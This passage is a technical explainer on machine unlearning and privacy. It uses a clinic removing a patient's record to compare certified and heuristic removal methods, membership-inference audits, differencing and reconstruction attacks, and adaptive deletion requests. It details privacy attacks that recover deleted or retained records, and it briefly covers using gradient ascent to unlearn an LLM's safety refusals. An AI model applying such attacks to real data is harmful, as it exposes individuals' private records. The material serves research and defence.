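The list b has one random number for each weight, and b·w is the sum of each number times its weight. The clinic keeps b secret. The gradient of the ordinary loss at the trained weights is now −b even if nobody has left. After a removal it is −b plus the leftover, and if b varies much more than the leftover, the insurer can hardly tell the two cases apart. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each entry of b needs a standard deviation of about 4.9 times the bound, or 0.05 for the million patients. Noise of this size barely moves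 the weights, because with so many records the loss rises very steeply away from its minimum.

A clinic that trained in the ordinary way has no random term b, and would have to retrain to add one. The update can still bring its weights very close to the retrained ones, but Guo and colleagues' certificate does not cover the result. If the clinic did train with b, the certificate covers only a limited number of removals. The bound on the leftover gradient after T successive removals is T times the bound for one, so a b sized for one removal is too small for a hundred.

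The method also requires a small model, because H has d² entries for d weights and inverting it takes on the order of d³ operations. A computer finishes the billion operations for 1,000 weights almost at once, but a million weights require 10¹⁸ operations, and H then has a trillion entries.

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, November 2026) examines how errors build up when patients leave one at a time and each correction starts from the previous result. In its method, the clinic corrects the weights and adds Gaussian noise to them before each release, instead of adding noise during training. The guarantee compares the published model with a retrained model plus the same amount of noise. A convex model trained without b can therefore qualify, provided training reached the exact minimum.

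Close to the minimum, a Newton step roughly squares the error, so a few steps per deletion keep inherited errors from accumulating. Under their assumptions about the data, the number needed is:

| What the clinic keeps between deletions | Guarantee for each release separately | Guarantee for the whole series of releases |
|---|---|---|
| The unpublished weights, without noise | 1 | 2 |
| Only the published weights | 2 | 3 |

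Keeping only the published weights takes an extra step because each correction starts from weights that still contain the noise added for the last release. In one experiment with 1,200 records and 300 weights, the average distance from the retrained weights at the start of the 300th deletion was 3,347 times the target, nearly all of it due to noise. The first step cut the distance to 139 times the target, and the remaining steps cut it to 0.03 times.

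Shang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, their method cannot work with fewer steps. They avoid inverting H by solving for the step approximately, which makes the method practical for larger models, though the models must still be convex. The order of deletions must also not depend on the published models, so the theorem does not cover a patient who asks to be removed because of something the last published model revealed about her.

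### Noisy fine-tuning

*Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that continues training on the updated data, adding noise at every step. If the loss is strongly convex, each step brings a model trained with Alice's record closer to one trained without it, and the noise hides the remaining difference. With small batches, the method needed only 2% of the gradient computations of earlier gradient-based methods for similar accuracy and the same guarantee. But it doesn't suit neural networks, whose losses aren't strongly convex, and a clinic can't use it unless the original training used the same noisy steps.

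Koloskova and colleagues remove both conditions. The clinic clips the trained weights to norm C₀, as for output perturbation. It then repeats the following step T times, using only retained data:

new w = old w − γ × clip(g) + noise

Here g is the gradient of a batch, clipped to norm C₁, γ is the learning rate, and the noise for each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The step resembles DP-SGD, but it clips the whole batch's gradient instead of each patient's, because it only has to hide the patients who left. The clinic then repairs the model with ordinary training on the retained data. This training counts as post-processing because it doesn't use the forget set.

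To see why the trace of the forget set shrinks, imagine two runs of this procedure with the same batches. One starts from the clinic's model and the other from a model trained without the forget set. After clipping, they start at most 2C₀ apart. A step can push them at most 2γC₁ further apart, because neither clipped gradient is longer than C₁. Over T steps, the noise therefore has to hide a total gap of at most

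G = 2(C₀ + C₁γT)

The noise can bring the two runs together gradually. Suppose that at one step, the second run's noise happens to be shifted by a distance a towards the first run. The runs are then closer by a, and if a is small compared with σ, the shifted noise is almost as likely as unshifted noise. After enough such shifts the runs coincide, so the final weights are nearly as likely from one starting point as from the other.

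The privacy cost of a shift grows with a²/σ². Hiding the whole gap in one step costs G²/σ². Hiding it in T equal parts costs T × (G/T)²/σ², or G²/(Tσ²), which is T times less. The full proof gives the noise needed for (ε, δ)-unlearning:

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

It requires no assumption about the shape of the loss, because clipping limits everything the shape could affect. It does limit the learning rate. With γ fixed, the C₁γT term eventually dominates, and extra steps then require more noise.

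If the clinic chooses γ = C₀/(C₁T), the term in brackets is always 2C₀, and

σ² = 36 ln(1/δ) × C₀² / (ε²T)

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about 20C₀ for one step, 2C₀ for each of 100 steps and 0.2C₀ for each of 10,000. The variance per step falls as 1/T over T steps, so the total variance stays at about 414C₀², compared with 94C₀² for one-shot output perturbation. Spreading the noise over more steps therefore doesn't reduce the total, and any gain has to come from the training between noise additions, which can repair some of the damage before more noise is added.

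With this learning rate, all T training steps together can move the weights by at most C₀, while the accumulated noise in a network of 20,000 weights has a length of about 2,900C₀, so training can do little to repair the damage from the noise. Koloskova and colleagues also analyse a version with weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step and so makes the original model's contribution fall exponentially. Their simple formula for this version applies only when each step removes more than half of every weight.

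They tested the method on the same small image classifier and forget set as output perturbation, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps, and ordinary training followed. The number of passes through the data needed to reach a given accuracy was:

| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once, then training | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
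| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The savings were smaller in a more realistic test, where they froze a network pretrained on public photographs and applied unlearning only to the layers trained on top of it. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, noisy fine-tuning reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, and retraining took 34. A model trained using DP-SGD, with group privacy covering the whole forget set, never exceeded 20% in 50 passes, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50. For large forget sets, noisy fine-tuning is clearly the better of the two certified methods, but it is only slightly faster than retraining.

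### Whether noisy fine-tuning saves anything

Koloskova and colleagues attribute the faster recovery to useful information that survives the noise. As with output perturbation, different starting values may explain it instead. In one run they describe, weight decay halved the weights at each of 30 steps, so the original weights shrank to less than a billionth of their size, with fresh noise added.

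Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give a general argument for the same doubt. The certificate covers any two starting points inside the clipping radius, and one can be a network with random weights. Suppose that unlearning and repair, starting from the clinic's model, miss a target accuracy in 1% of runs. At ε = 1, the same procedure starting from random weights misses it in at most about 2.7% of runs, so the clinic could have retrained from random weights in the same time. Unlearning with a certificate this broad therefore cannot be much faster than the best way of retraining.

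The argument applies to methods that fix the number of steps without regard to the starting model. It also assumes that slightly lower reliability wouldn't make retraining much faster. It is persuasive within those limits, and it seems to be a reason to prove a narrower guarantee. The certificate need only cover the clinic's model and one retrained without the forget set, which are probably much closer together than 2C₀.

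Dolgova and Stich do this in a variant first published in January 2026. They replace 2C₀ with an estimate of the distance between the two models when both trainings use the same random choices. They split the space of weights into blocks at right angles to each other and add noise to one block at a time while the others stay fixed. A step that disturbs a tenth of the directions adds a noise vector about a third as long as one that disturbs them all, which makes later repair easier, though the noise on each weight is no smaller.

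On CIFAR-10, plain noisy fine-tuning reduced a small vision transformer's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary training did not restore it. The block method largely avoided such collapses. When the forget set was every photograph of one class, the block method reached 83.4% accuracy in under a minute. Retraining reached 86.1% but took 46 minutes.

The certificate depends on the estimated distance, which Dolgova and Stich obtained from ten pairs of training runs. They state the guarantee on the condition that the estimate holds. Even if all ten distances fall below the chosen value, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, and a failure of the estimate has the same effect as a larger δ. Ten pairs require twenty training runs, so the clinic saves time only if it can reuse the estimate for many later requests. The estimate might not work for Alice's request,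 because one based on random deletions could be too small for a patient with an unusual record.

### Continued training without noise

The clinic could also leave out the noise and continue training on the other patients' records. Neural networks forget old examples as they train on new ones, an effect Jagielski and colleagues measured in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022). As *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) restates their definition, a training algorithm has forgotten an example k steps after last using it if a chosen privacy attack succeeds at a rate of at most α.

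They found that ordinary image, speech and language models forget in this sense. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) adds that membership inference succeeded less often on examples from early in training than on later ones. A related 2018 proof by Feldman and colleagues shows that earlier examples gain protection as training continues, but it requires a convex loss and noise at every step. Koloskova and colleagues built on that proof and used clipping to remove the need for convexity, but they still needed the noise.

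In the regression with three weights, example 3 alone determined the third weight, which ended at about 3. If the clinic removes example 3 and continues training on the other two, the gradient for the third weight is always zero, so the weight stays at about 3. Weight decay would shrink it but never bring it exactly to zero, the value it would have after retraining from scratch without example 3.

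Training on the retained data barely changes a large network's weights in many directions, so Alice's influence could persist there. *Memorization in deep learning* summarises a 2022 experiment in which fine-tuning made a network forget mislabelled examples quickly but unusual ones slowly. In Dolgova and Stich's comparison, a network that had continued training without one class still recognised 53% of that class's training photographs, while a retrained network recognised none. Continued training takes little compute and often reduces a leak, but the reduction for a particular patient cannot be known without testing.

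Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 works, divide approximate unlearning into methods without certificates, certified methods for convex models and certified methods for other models. The methods above differ in what they require as follows:

| Method | Preparation during training | Data needed later | Noise | Computation per request | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
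| Full retraining | None | All retained records | None | A full training run | Exact |
| SISA | Separate models, saved weights | Retained records in the affected shards | None | Part of the training of each affected shard | Exact |
| Newton update | Random term in the loss | All retained records | During training | About d³ operations | Certified for convex models |
| Newton steps with noisy releases | Training to the exact minimum | All retained records | At each release | One to three approximate steps | Certified for convex models |
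| Noisy fine-tuning | None | All retained records | At each step of the noisy phase | Somewhat less than retraining in small tests | Certified for any loss |
| Continued training | None | Retained records | None | Usually a few passes | None |

### Without the retained data

Every method in the table needs other patients' records. Another hospital that received only the finished model has none, and Alice's clinic may have deleted its records after training. Without them, the usual approach is gradient ascent, which needs only the model and the examples to be forgotten (the forget set). It takes training steps in reverse, which raises the loss on those examples.

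In October 2026, Radić and colleagues proved that no method with only these two inputs can work for every learning algorithm. The median hospital bill was one example. Another is a rule that separates healthy from sick patients by a test score between −10 and 10. Training puts the cut-off halfway between the highest healthy score and the lowest sick one. Consider two clinics with three patients each:

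| | Healthy | Sick | Cut-off | Cut-off after removing one sick patient with −9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic | −10 | −9, −9 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Second clinic | −10 | −9, 10 | −9.5 | 0 |

In the first clinic, another patient with the same score remains, so the cut-off should stay the same. In the second, the next sick patient has a score of 10, so the cut-off should move to 0. But the removal method receives the same cut-off and the same patient to remove in both cases, so it must produce the same distribution of outputs.

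Adding noise cannot make the method remove the example unless it also makes the rule nearly useless. Suppose that, when there is nothing to remove, the method returns a cut-off within 4.7 of the correct one 99% of the time. No output can be that close to both −9.5 and 0, so in at least one of the clinics the method's cut-off is off by more than 4.7 at least half the time. If that clinic retrained and applied the method with nothing to remove, an error that large would occur 1% of the time. It is therefore at least 50 times as likely after removal as after retraining, so ε must be at least ln 50, or 3.9, when δ is negligible.

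For some learners, deleting one example and retraining can change the weights by any amount. One is the hard-margin support vector machine, which finds the separating line that stays as far as possible from both groups. Radić and colleagues show that, for this learner, a method that adds a fixed amount of noise has no finite ε that holds for all datasets.

To handle m deletions without access to the other records, a cut-off rule must in effect store the lowest score among sick patients and the next m scores above it. In a closely related example, Radić and colleagues prove that removing up to m patients almost exactly requires about m times as much information about the data as the cut-off itself contains. If the cut-off contains 10 bits, preparing for 100 deletions requires about 1,000 bits.

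The theorem doesn't show that gradient ascent fails on every model. A model that stored its whole dataset could handle any deletion request, and neural networks memorise a good deal of their training data. Radić and colleagues leave open whether a certified method could use what a network has memorised. Until someone finds such a method, a hospital that has only the model should not expect a certificate that holds for every request.

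### When the order of training matters

Language models usually train in stages, perhaps first on general text, then on clinical notes and finally on conversations. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that this is a further problem for methods that use only gradients from the forget set. Two models trained on the same data in different orders can end with different weights, and gradient ascent can then drive them further apart.

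The proof is for linear regression with more weights than examples. In the simplest case, the forget set is one example whose input has norm 1, and the loss is the squared error. Each step of gradient ascent multiplies any difference between the two models' predictions for this example by 1 + 2η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.05, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps. At most one of the models can then stay close to a given retrained model, and a method that isn't given the order of training cannot identify which one it is updating.

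The method still fails if it runs for long, even if each model should arguably have its own target because retraining also has an order. The distance between two fixed targets stays the same, while the distance between the models keeps growing. But long gradient ascent ruins a model anyway, so only the first few steps matter in practice.

Yu and colleagues tested this on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, on general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics problems and polite refusals of unsafe requests. They varied the position of the refusals in the order, then unlearned them with gradient ascent and two gentler related methods. Models trained in different orders diverged within a few steps. In one 8-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals came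 first in training, but by only 2.9 when they came last. In two of the larger models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed between orders by up to 20 percentage points.

Unlearning was almost always slowest when the forget set had come last in training. The training order also affected whether unlearning one phrasing of an unsafe answer suppressed a second phrasing. In a smaller experiment with six orders, the second phrasing was suppressed in two and survived in four. For Alice, survival would mean that the model stops repeating a sentence from her notes but still states her diagnosis in other words.

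The experiments by Yu and colleagues show that the method cannot be right for all of the models, but not how far any of them was from the target, because the results were not compared with retrained models. The finding also doesn't cover methods that use retained data, require preparation during training or come with a certificate. If a clinic saved the weights before each training stage and used Alice's notes only in the last one, it is easier to restore the weights from before that stage and repeat it without her notes.

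## What an observer can still learn after a deletion

Suppose the clinic has used one of these methods and tells Alice that her influence is gone. What the insurer can still learn depends on whether it sees only the updated model, has kept a copy of the old one, or also knows who asked to have their data removed. Some of what it can learn concerns patients who made no such request.

### The updated model alone

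Gradient ascent and continued training without noise are forms of heuristic unlearning, which changes a model until it seems to have forgotten the deleted examples but doesn't prove that it has. Some methods combine the two. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retained data. SCRUB trains the model's outputs to match the original model's on the retained data and differ from them on the forget set. Because these methods come without a proof, developers usually judge them by membership inference.

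The usual test of unlearning applies one rule to every example. A tester collects the updated model's confidence on forgotten examples and on examples it never trained on, then checks whether a simple classifier can tell the two groups apart. This test can miss the remaining influence of Alice's record. Suppose models typically give the correct diagnosis 90% confidence for patients outside the training set, but models trained without Alice's record give hers only 10%, because her illness is rare. After heuristic unlearning, the model gives her diagnosis 40% confidence. The classifier labels her record as never trained on because 40% is well below the typical 90%, even though it is four times the confidence expected from a model trained without her record.

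Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues built a test that makes the second comparison in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024). For each example, they collect the confidence of many models that trained on it and then unlearned it, and of many models that never had it. They convert each confidence p to ln(p/(1 − p)), fit a bell curve to each group, and check which curve makes the updated model's value more likely. For Alice, a confidence of 40% becomes −0.41 and 10% becomes −2.20. If the two curves are centred on those values and both have a standard deviation of 0.6, a value of −0.41 is about 86 times as likely after unlearning as it is if the clinic never held her record.

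The researchers trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From each classifier they made 40 models, each of which had unlearned a different set of 200 photographs, for a total of 10,240. Before unlearning, the average test and the per-example test were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best heuristic methods, the average test was right less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The per-example test's margin over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the average test scored 54%, the per-example test would score about 58% to 62%.

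Even the second figure is an average, and under every method some forgotten photographs were easier to detect after unlearning than before. Detection also depends a good deal on chance. The test usually recognised one photograph, but it failed on ten of 100 models that differed only in the order of their data. If an attack on the clinic's one updated model fails to find Alice, the failure may be due to chance.

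The results were worse for language. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones, which included invented private facts such as a person's salary. The model memorised all 300. They then tried unlearning with gradient ascent and with continued training. The per-example test stayed above 80% accuracy except on random strings. One method nearly succeeded on those after two passes, but by the tenth they were as easy to detect as before unlearning, because their loss had become abnormally large. If a model assigned Alice's diagnosis a much lower probability than any retrained model would, that would also reveal that her record had been in the training data.

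The right moment to stop therefore differs from one example to the next. Hayes and colleagues stopped unlearning each string once its loss matched that of models not trained on it. But unlearning the other strings often kept raising its loss, and the test was still more than 75% accurate. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* uses a stricter version of the test and also finds that unlearned texts remain detectable with very high confidence.

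Heuristic unlearning is easier to start from a privately trained model, because no record had much influence to begin with. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, applied three heuristic methods to image classifiers trained with DP-SGD at ε = 2 and ε = 6. They trained 500 models on random halves of the data and measured, for each photograph, the ratio of an attack's true positive rate to its false positive rate. Every unlearned photograph became safer, whereas a small share became riskier in models trained without differential privacy.

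But some retained photographs now exceeded the limit set by ε, and more did when the forget set held the photographs that had been most at risk. This can happen because these methods use the training data again without a privacy guarantee, so post-processing no longer protects the result. I would trust the paper's warning that this can happen more than its count of violations. With about 250 models on each side, eight correct detections and one false alarm give a ratio of 8, which already exceeds the limit of 7.4 at ε = 2. The paper also compares ε sometimes with the logarithm of the ratio and sometimes with the ratio itself, which would be far too strict.

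Testing only the forgotten example can also miss what the model still knows about very similar inputs. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, make many slightly altered copies of a forgotten photograph and compute

residual knowledge = share of copies the updated model labels correctly / share a retrained model labels correctly

If the updated model recognises 60 of 100 altered copies of Alice's scan and a retrained model recognises 40, the ratio is 1.5. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of forgotten photographs showed residual knowledge under alterations with a norm of about 0.03, too small for a person to notice. Two retrained models would also differ on some copies, so part of this difference from retraining may be ordinary variation.

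They also measured how many passes of further training a model needed to relearn the forget set, which was half of one class:

| CIFAR-10 model | Error on forgotten photographs | Accuracy on new photographs | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 94.8% | – |
| Retrained | 9.5% | 93.3% | 17 |
| Continued training | 0% | 94.3% | 0.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.4% | 86.0% | 1 |
| NegGrad+ | 14.0% | 92.0% | 1 |
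| SCRUB | 12.5% | 92.7% | over 30 |
| Hsu and colleagues' method | 14.6% | 92.6% | over 30 |

Continued training had removed almost nothing. NegGrad+ looks close to retraining in the first two columns, but the model relearned the forgotten photographs in one pass. Hsu and colleagues' own method penalises the model for recognising altered copies. The resulting model makes more errors on the forgotten photographs than a retrained model does, and a per-example test might detect that difference.

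Hsu and colleagues also prove that certified unlearning cannot rule out disagreements on altered inputs. But the probability of disagreement that their proof guarantees is at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), which is about one in 30,000 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. A certificate covers any test on the updated model, including tests with altered inputs, so residual knowledge is mainly a problem for heuristic methods.

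### Audits and proof of deletion

Che and colleagues ran real unlearning methods on language models until the text counted as forgotten under a standard check for verbatim output. They conclude that testing for one kind of trace certifies nothing about the other kinds. In their experiments on real models, every membership audit flagged one planted text that their extraction attacks could not recover, the reverse of the planted secret that the usual audits missed. If a clinic promises Alice that the model won't repeat her notes and that nobody can tell she was in the data, it has to test each promise separately.

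*SMI* (2026) raises a more basic objection to membership tests. An ordinary attack learns to separate training examples from examples the model never trained on, but an unlearned example belongs to neither group, and *SMI* proves that this mismatch causes errors an auditor cannot observe. It proposes instead to estimate what proportion of the forget set still looks like training data, with a range of uncertainty, which doesn't require training extra models. But the estimate describes the forget set as a whole, so it could miss one badly exposed patient.

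*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses repeated runs of training and unlearning to estimate a lower bound on the ε of certified unlearning, much as audits of DP-SGD do. The clinic could run such an audit before it adopts a method. The audit can show that ε is at least some value, but it cannot give an upper bound.

Alice can't run it, because she sees one model and doesn't control the training. An early proposal by Sommer and colleagues had people plant a hidden pattern in their own data before training. If the model still responds to the pattern after a deletion, the model's owner probably kept their data. A patient would have to plan this before her first appointment, and altering a medical record could be dangerous.

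*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that even retraining from scratch doesn't prove to an outsider that an example was deleted. The clinic could retrain correctly and still be unable to prove it to Alice, since neither the new weights nor a training log is proof. The paper argues that developers should design unlearning to produce evidence, and reports that its framework does so without compromising privacy. It tests that claim against particular membership attacks and leaves attackers who adapt to the framework for later work.

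### The models before and after

If the insurer has both versions, perfect unlearning can make things worse for Alice. Suppose the clinic publishes the exact total of its patients' hospital bills. On Monday it is $4,120,317,450. Alice asks for deletion, and on Tuesday it is $4,120,309,200. The insurer can subtract one total from the other to learn that her bill was $8,250. Tuesday's total is exactly what the clinic would have published if it had never had her bill, so the removal meets the strictest definition of unlearning, but that definition doesn't cover someone who sees both totals.

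The same comparison works on trained models. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 5,000 records each, then retrained each from scratch with one record deleted. Their attacker first trains and retrains similar models on other data to learn what a deletion looks like, then submits a record to both the original and retrained models and compares their predicted probabilities. The table gives each attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random deleted record above a random record that neither model used. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

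| Dataset and model | Attack on the old model alone | Attack on both models |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Accident, decision tree | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| MNIST, small neural network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

In the first three rows, the old model alone revealed nothing useful, and the deletion itself exposed the record. Comparing the old and new models cancels out what they have in common and leaves mostly the effect of the deleted record. The attack barely worked on handwritten digits, so the danger varies a great deal between models. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also combines information from both models and reports strong results across several datasets and architectures.

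Deleting several records at once helps hide each of them. In one test on Insta-NY, the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when ten of the 5,000 records were deleted together. The attack was also weaker against SISA, where the models trained on other shards dilute the change. Publishing only the predicted label cut the AUC for logistic regression from 0.976 to 0.546, while publishing only the highest probability hardly helped.

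DP-SGD worked best. With ε = 4.64 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for each logistic regression, the same attack scored 0.519. DP-SGD still protects Alice after the deletion because only the old model used her record, and that model's ε limits how much it can reveal. If a patient stays, both the old and retrained models use the record, so the two privacy losses add up.

However, each training run must draw fresh noise. Suppose the clinic publishes a private count of patients with Alice's disease, removes her record, and publishes the count again with the same random seed. If the noise is −3 both times, the counts of 1,300 and 1,299 become 1,297 and 1,296. Each figure is private by itself, but the difference shows that the patient whose record was removed had the disease.

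### Requests that respond to the model

In practice, people may ask for deletion because of a model's output, a case not considered so far. For example, a security researcher might publish an attack that exposes certain patients, who then all ask the clinic to delete their data. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that such requests can break methods that otherwise achieve exact unlearning.

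The counterexample uses SISA with three shards. Suppose 900 patients each have two identical records, and the program assigns every record to a random shard. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the diagnosis of any patient with a record in the shard and no answer for the rest. The ensemble needs two votes, so it returns the correct diagnosis only if the patient's two records are in different shards. This happens with probability 2/3, or for about 600 patients.

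Those 600 patients then ask the clinic to delete their records. SISA removes the records and retrains the affected shards. The other 300 patients have both copies in one shard, so the updated ensemble gets none of them right. Retraining from scratch would assign the remaining records to new shards, and the new ensemble would get about 200 of the 300 right. The two models differ so much that an observer can easily tell which procedure the clinic used.

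The problem comes from keeping the old random assignment of examples to shards. SISA's guarantee assumes that deletion requests don't depend on this assignment, but these requests depended on published predictions, which depended on the assignment. Methods that use no randomness, or draw it only after the request arrives, do not have this problem.

Gupta and colleagues' remedy uses differential privacy to protect the random choices made in training rather than the patients' records. The clinic adds noise to the shards' votes so that its answers reveal little about those choices. Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, and when none is left the clinic retrains everything with a new random assignment. Gupta and colleagues prove that, under this scheme, a removal method that is safe for requests fixed in advance stays safe, with somewhat weaker parameters, for requests chosen in response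 to the answers.

They also attacked neural networks on three image datasets, with two or six shards and every shard's model public. The attacker guessed that each photograph belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the photographs that seemed to be in the first half of the shards. This left a detectable difference in accuracy between the two halves, which retraining would not produce. Adding modest noise in training stopped the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly. The theorem requires much more noise than this, and the authors say that their bounds would not give useful parameters in most realistic settings.

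*Forget Unlearning* (Rishav Chourasia and Neil Shah, 2022) describes a problem that remains even after full retraining. Suppose the clinic runs a public message board. If Alice's message mentions Bob, somebody requests the deletion of Alice's message and then Bob's. Otherwise, they request the deletion of Alice's and then Charlie's. Later, a visitor who knows this rule sees that Bob's message is missing and Charlie's is still there. The visitor can infer that Alice's deleted message mentioned Bob. Rebuilding the board from the remaining messages doesn't help, because which messages remain depends on what Alice wrote.

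Chourasia and Shah conclude that comparison with retraining is a fundamentally flawed test when people can base deletion requests on previously released models. They instead require the result of a deletion to resemble something that does not depend on the deleted record. To meet this standard, a system has to protect the records that are still present, because otherwise a requester can encode information about one record in the pattern of later deletions. By their argument, the clinic has a reason to train with differential privacy even if it can retrain after every request.

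Their definition applies to each release separately, and Aloni Cohen, Refael Kohen, Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer object in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that this can miss a leak across releases. Suppose a system first publishes the random bits 0110. When Alice deletes her record, 1010, the system publishes 1100, which has a 1 wherever 0110 and 1010 differ. Each release looks random on its own, but anyone who has both can recover Alice's record by flipping the bits of 0110 wherever 1100 has a 1.

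### The patients who stay

Deleting Alice's data can also expose someone else's. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the median. Suppose five patients have bills of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $900, and the clinic publishes the median, $300. Alice, whose bill is $900, asks for deletion. The median of the other four is the average of $200 and $300, or $250. Anyone who saw both medians can compute 2 × $250 − $300 = $200, the exact bill of a patient who didn't ask for deletion.

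Publishing an exact median reveals a patient's bill even if nobody's data is deleted, so the leak could come from the median rather than the deletion. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that a differentially private algorithm can solve once, but solving it again after each deletion exposes almost everyone in the clinic's data.

An early version of the attack, adapted from work by Jain and colleagues, contains the main idea. Each record is a disease code from 1 to n, and a random half of the codes each belong to one real patient. The task is to estimate how many codes have a number of occurrences that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One record changes the answer by at most 1, so answering once needs only a little noise.

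The attacker also controls 3n records for every code. Since 3n is a multiple of 3, the remainder for a code is 1 if a real patient has it and 0 if not. To ask how many codes in some chosen group belong to real patients, the attacker deletes two of its own records for each code in the group:

| Code | Remainder before | Remainder after |
|---|---|---|
| In the group, with a real patient | 1 | 2 |
| In the group, without a real patient | 0 | 1 |
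| Outside the group, with a real patient | 1 | 1 |
| Outside the group, without a real patient | 0 | 0 |

Only codes in the first row count towards the new answer, so the attacker learns from it roughly how many real patients have a code in the group. Deleting one more record for each code in the group restores the original remainders, and the attacker can then ask about another group. Dwork and Yekhanin showed that about n such answers are enough to rebuild almost the whole list of patients if the errors in the answers are well below √n.

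With 1,000 codes, this attack uses three million controlled records to expose 500 patients, so it is hardly a practical threat. Cohen and colleagues reduce the number of controlled records by writing the attacker's questions into the task. In their version, the dataset contains blank records, and the number of blanks determines which batch of questions the algorithm must answer. The attacker controls the blanks and deletes them one at a time, so the algorithm answers every batch.

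Suppose there are a million codes and each batch has 100,000 questions. Ignoring constant factors, noise of about √100,000, or 316, on each answer protects the patients in one batch. To rebuild the list, an attacker needs the answers to all ten batches, with errors well below √1,000,000 = 1,000. Because the algorithm also estimates the number of blanks privately, moving from one batch to the next takes more than one deletion. If its estimate may be off by ten, 300 blank records are enough for the whole attack on a dataset with half a million patients. In the general theorem, the number of controlled records has to grow with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

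Perfect retraining gives no protection, because after each deletion it must solve the task accurately for the remaining data. The theorem shows that a clinic can satisfy any of the usual definitions of unlearning, including exact unlearning, and still leak almost its entire dataset. It holds for a task that Cohen and colleagues constructed for the proof, so it does not show that 300 deletions would expose the patients behind an image classifier or a language model.

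Tests on ordinary models have found much smaller effects. When Chen and colleagues attacked records that remained after one deletion, the AUC stayed below 0.6. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, NegGrad+ made nearly 70% of the retained photographs easier to detect, probably because it continues to train on them. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) also studies membership inference beyond the forgotten set.

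### Privacy for all releases together

One remedy is to make the whole sequence of releases differentially private, instead of each release by itself. The output in the definition is then every model or statistic released, taken together, and ε limits what someone who keeps them all can learn about any patient. A small ε rules out the reconstruction attack, because an attacker who could rebuild most of the patient list would learn far more about each patient than ε allows.

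The releases become less accurate because each patient who stays affects many of them. As with the clinic's 100 counts, hiding one person across the whole list takes about ten times as much noise on each release as hiding that person in only one. For sums, the tree algorithm is much more accurate. It publishes noisy subtotals over blocks of time and builds each new total from a few of them. With about 1,000 deletions, each deletion affects around ten subtotals, so the noise grows slowly. The error of any such method must grow at least with the logarithm of the number of deletions.

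For the constructed task, any private method must lose a lot of accuracy. If the errors stayed well below √n, where n is the number of codes, the attacker could rebuild the list. With a million codes, the answers would have to be wrong by around a thousand, although a single batch needs much less noise. A clinic that releases a new model after every request has a similar problem, which it can reduce by handling requests in batches and publishing less often.

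Cohen and colleagues propose a less demanding definition, called undeleted-safe. It places no limit on what the first release reveals and allows deletions to reveal the deleted values, but the later releases must reveal nothing else. Formally, a program called a simulator must be able to produce a sequence of releases distributed like the real ones, given only the first release and the deleted records. If such a program exists, the observer learns nothing new from the later releases about the patients who stayed.

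The exact total of the bills passes, because anyone who has the first total and the deleted bills can calculate every later total by subtraction. The median fails, because the new median can depend on a bill that the observer hasn't seen. No program could work out from a median of $300 and a deleted bill of $900 that the next bill down was $200.

The definition also combines well with differential privacy. The clinic can publish a noisy total once and subtract each departing patient's exact bill from it. The patients who stay keep the privacy protection of the first release, and the error doesn't grow as more people leave. The same approach works for models built from a few sums, such as the pneumonia predictor based on counts, but not for neural networks.

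In this scheme, though, subtracting one total from the other again gives exactly Alice's bill. Cohen and colleagues argue that she should be free to accept that risk and delete her data anyway. That is reasonable if the clinic tells her about the risk, but few patients would expect a deletion request to reveal the value they wanted deleted. The definition doesn't require erasure either, since a clinic that publishes an exact median once and then ignores every deletion request satisfies it.
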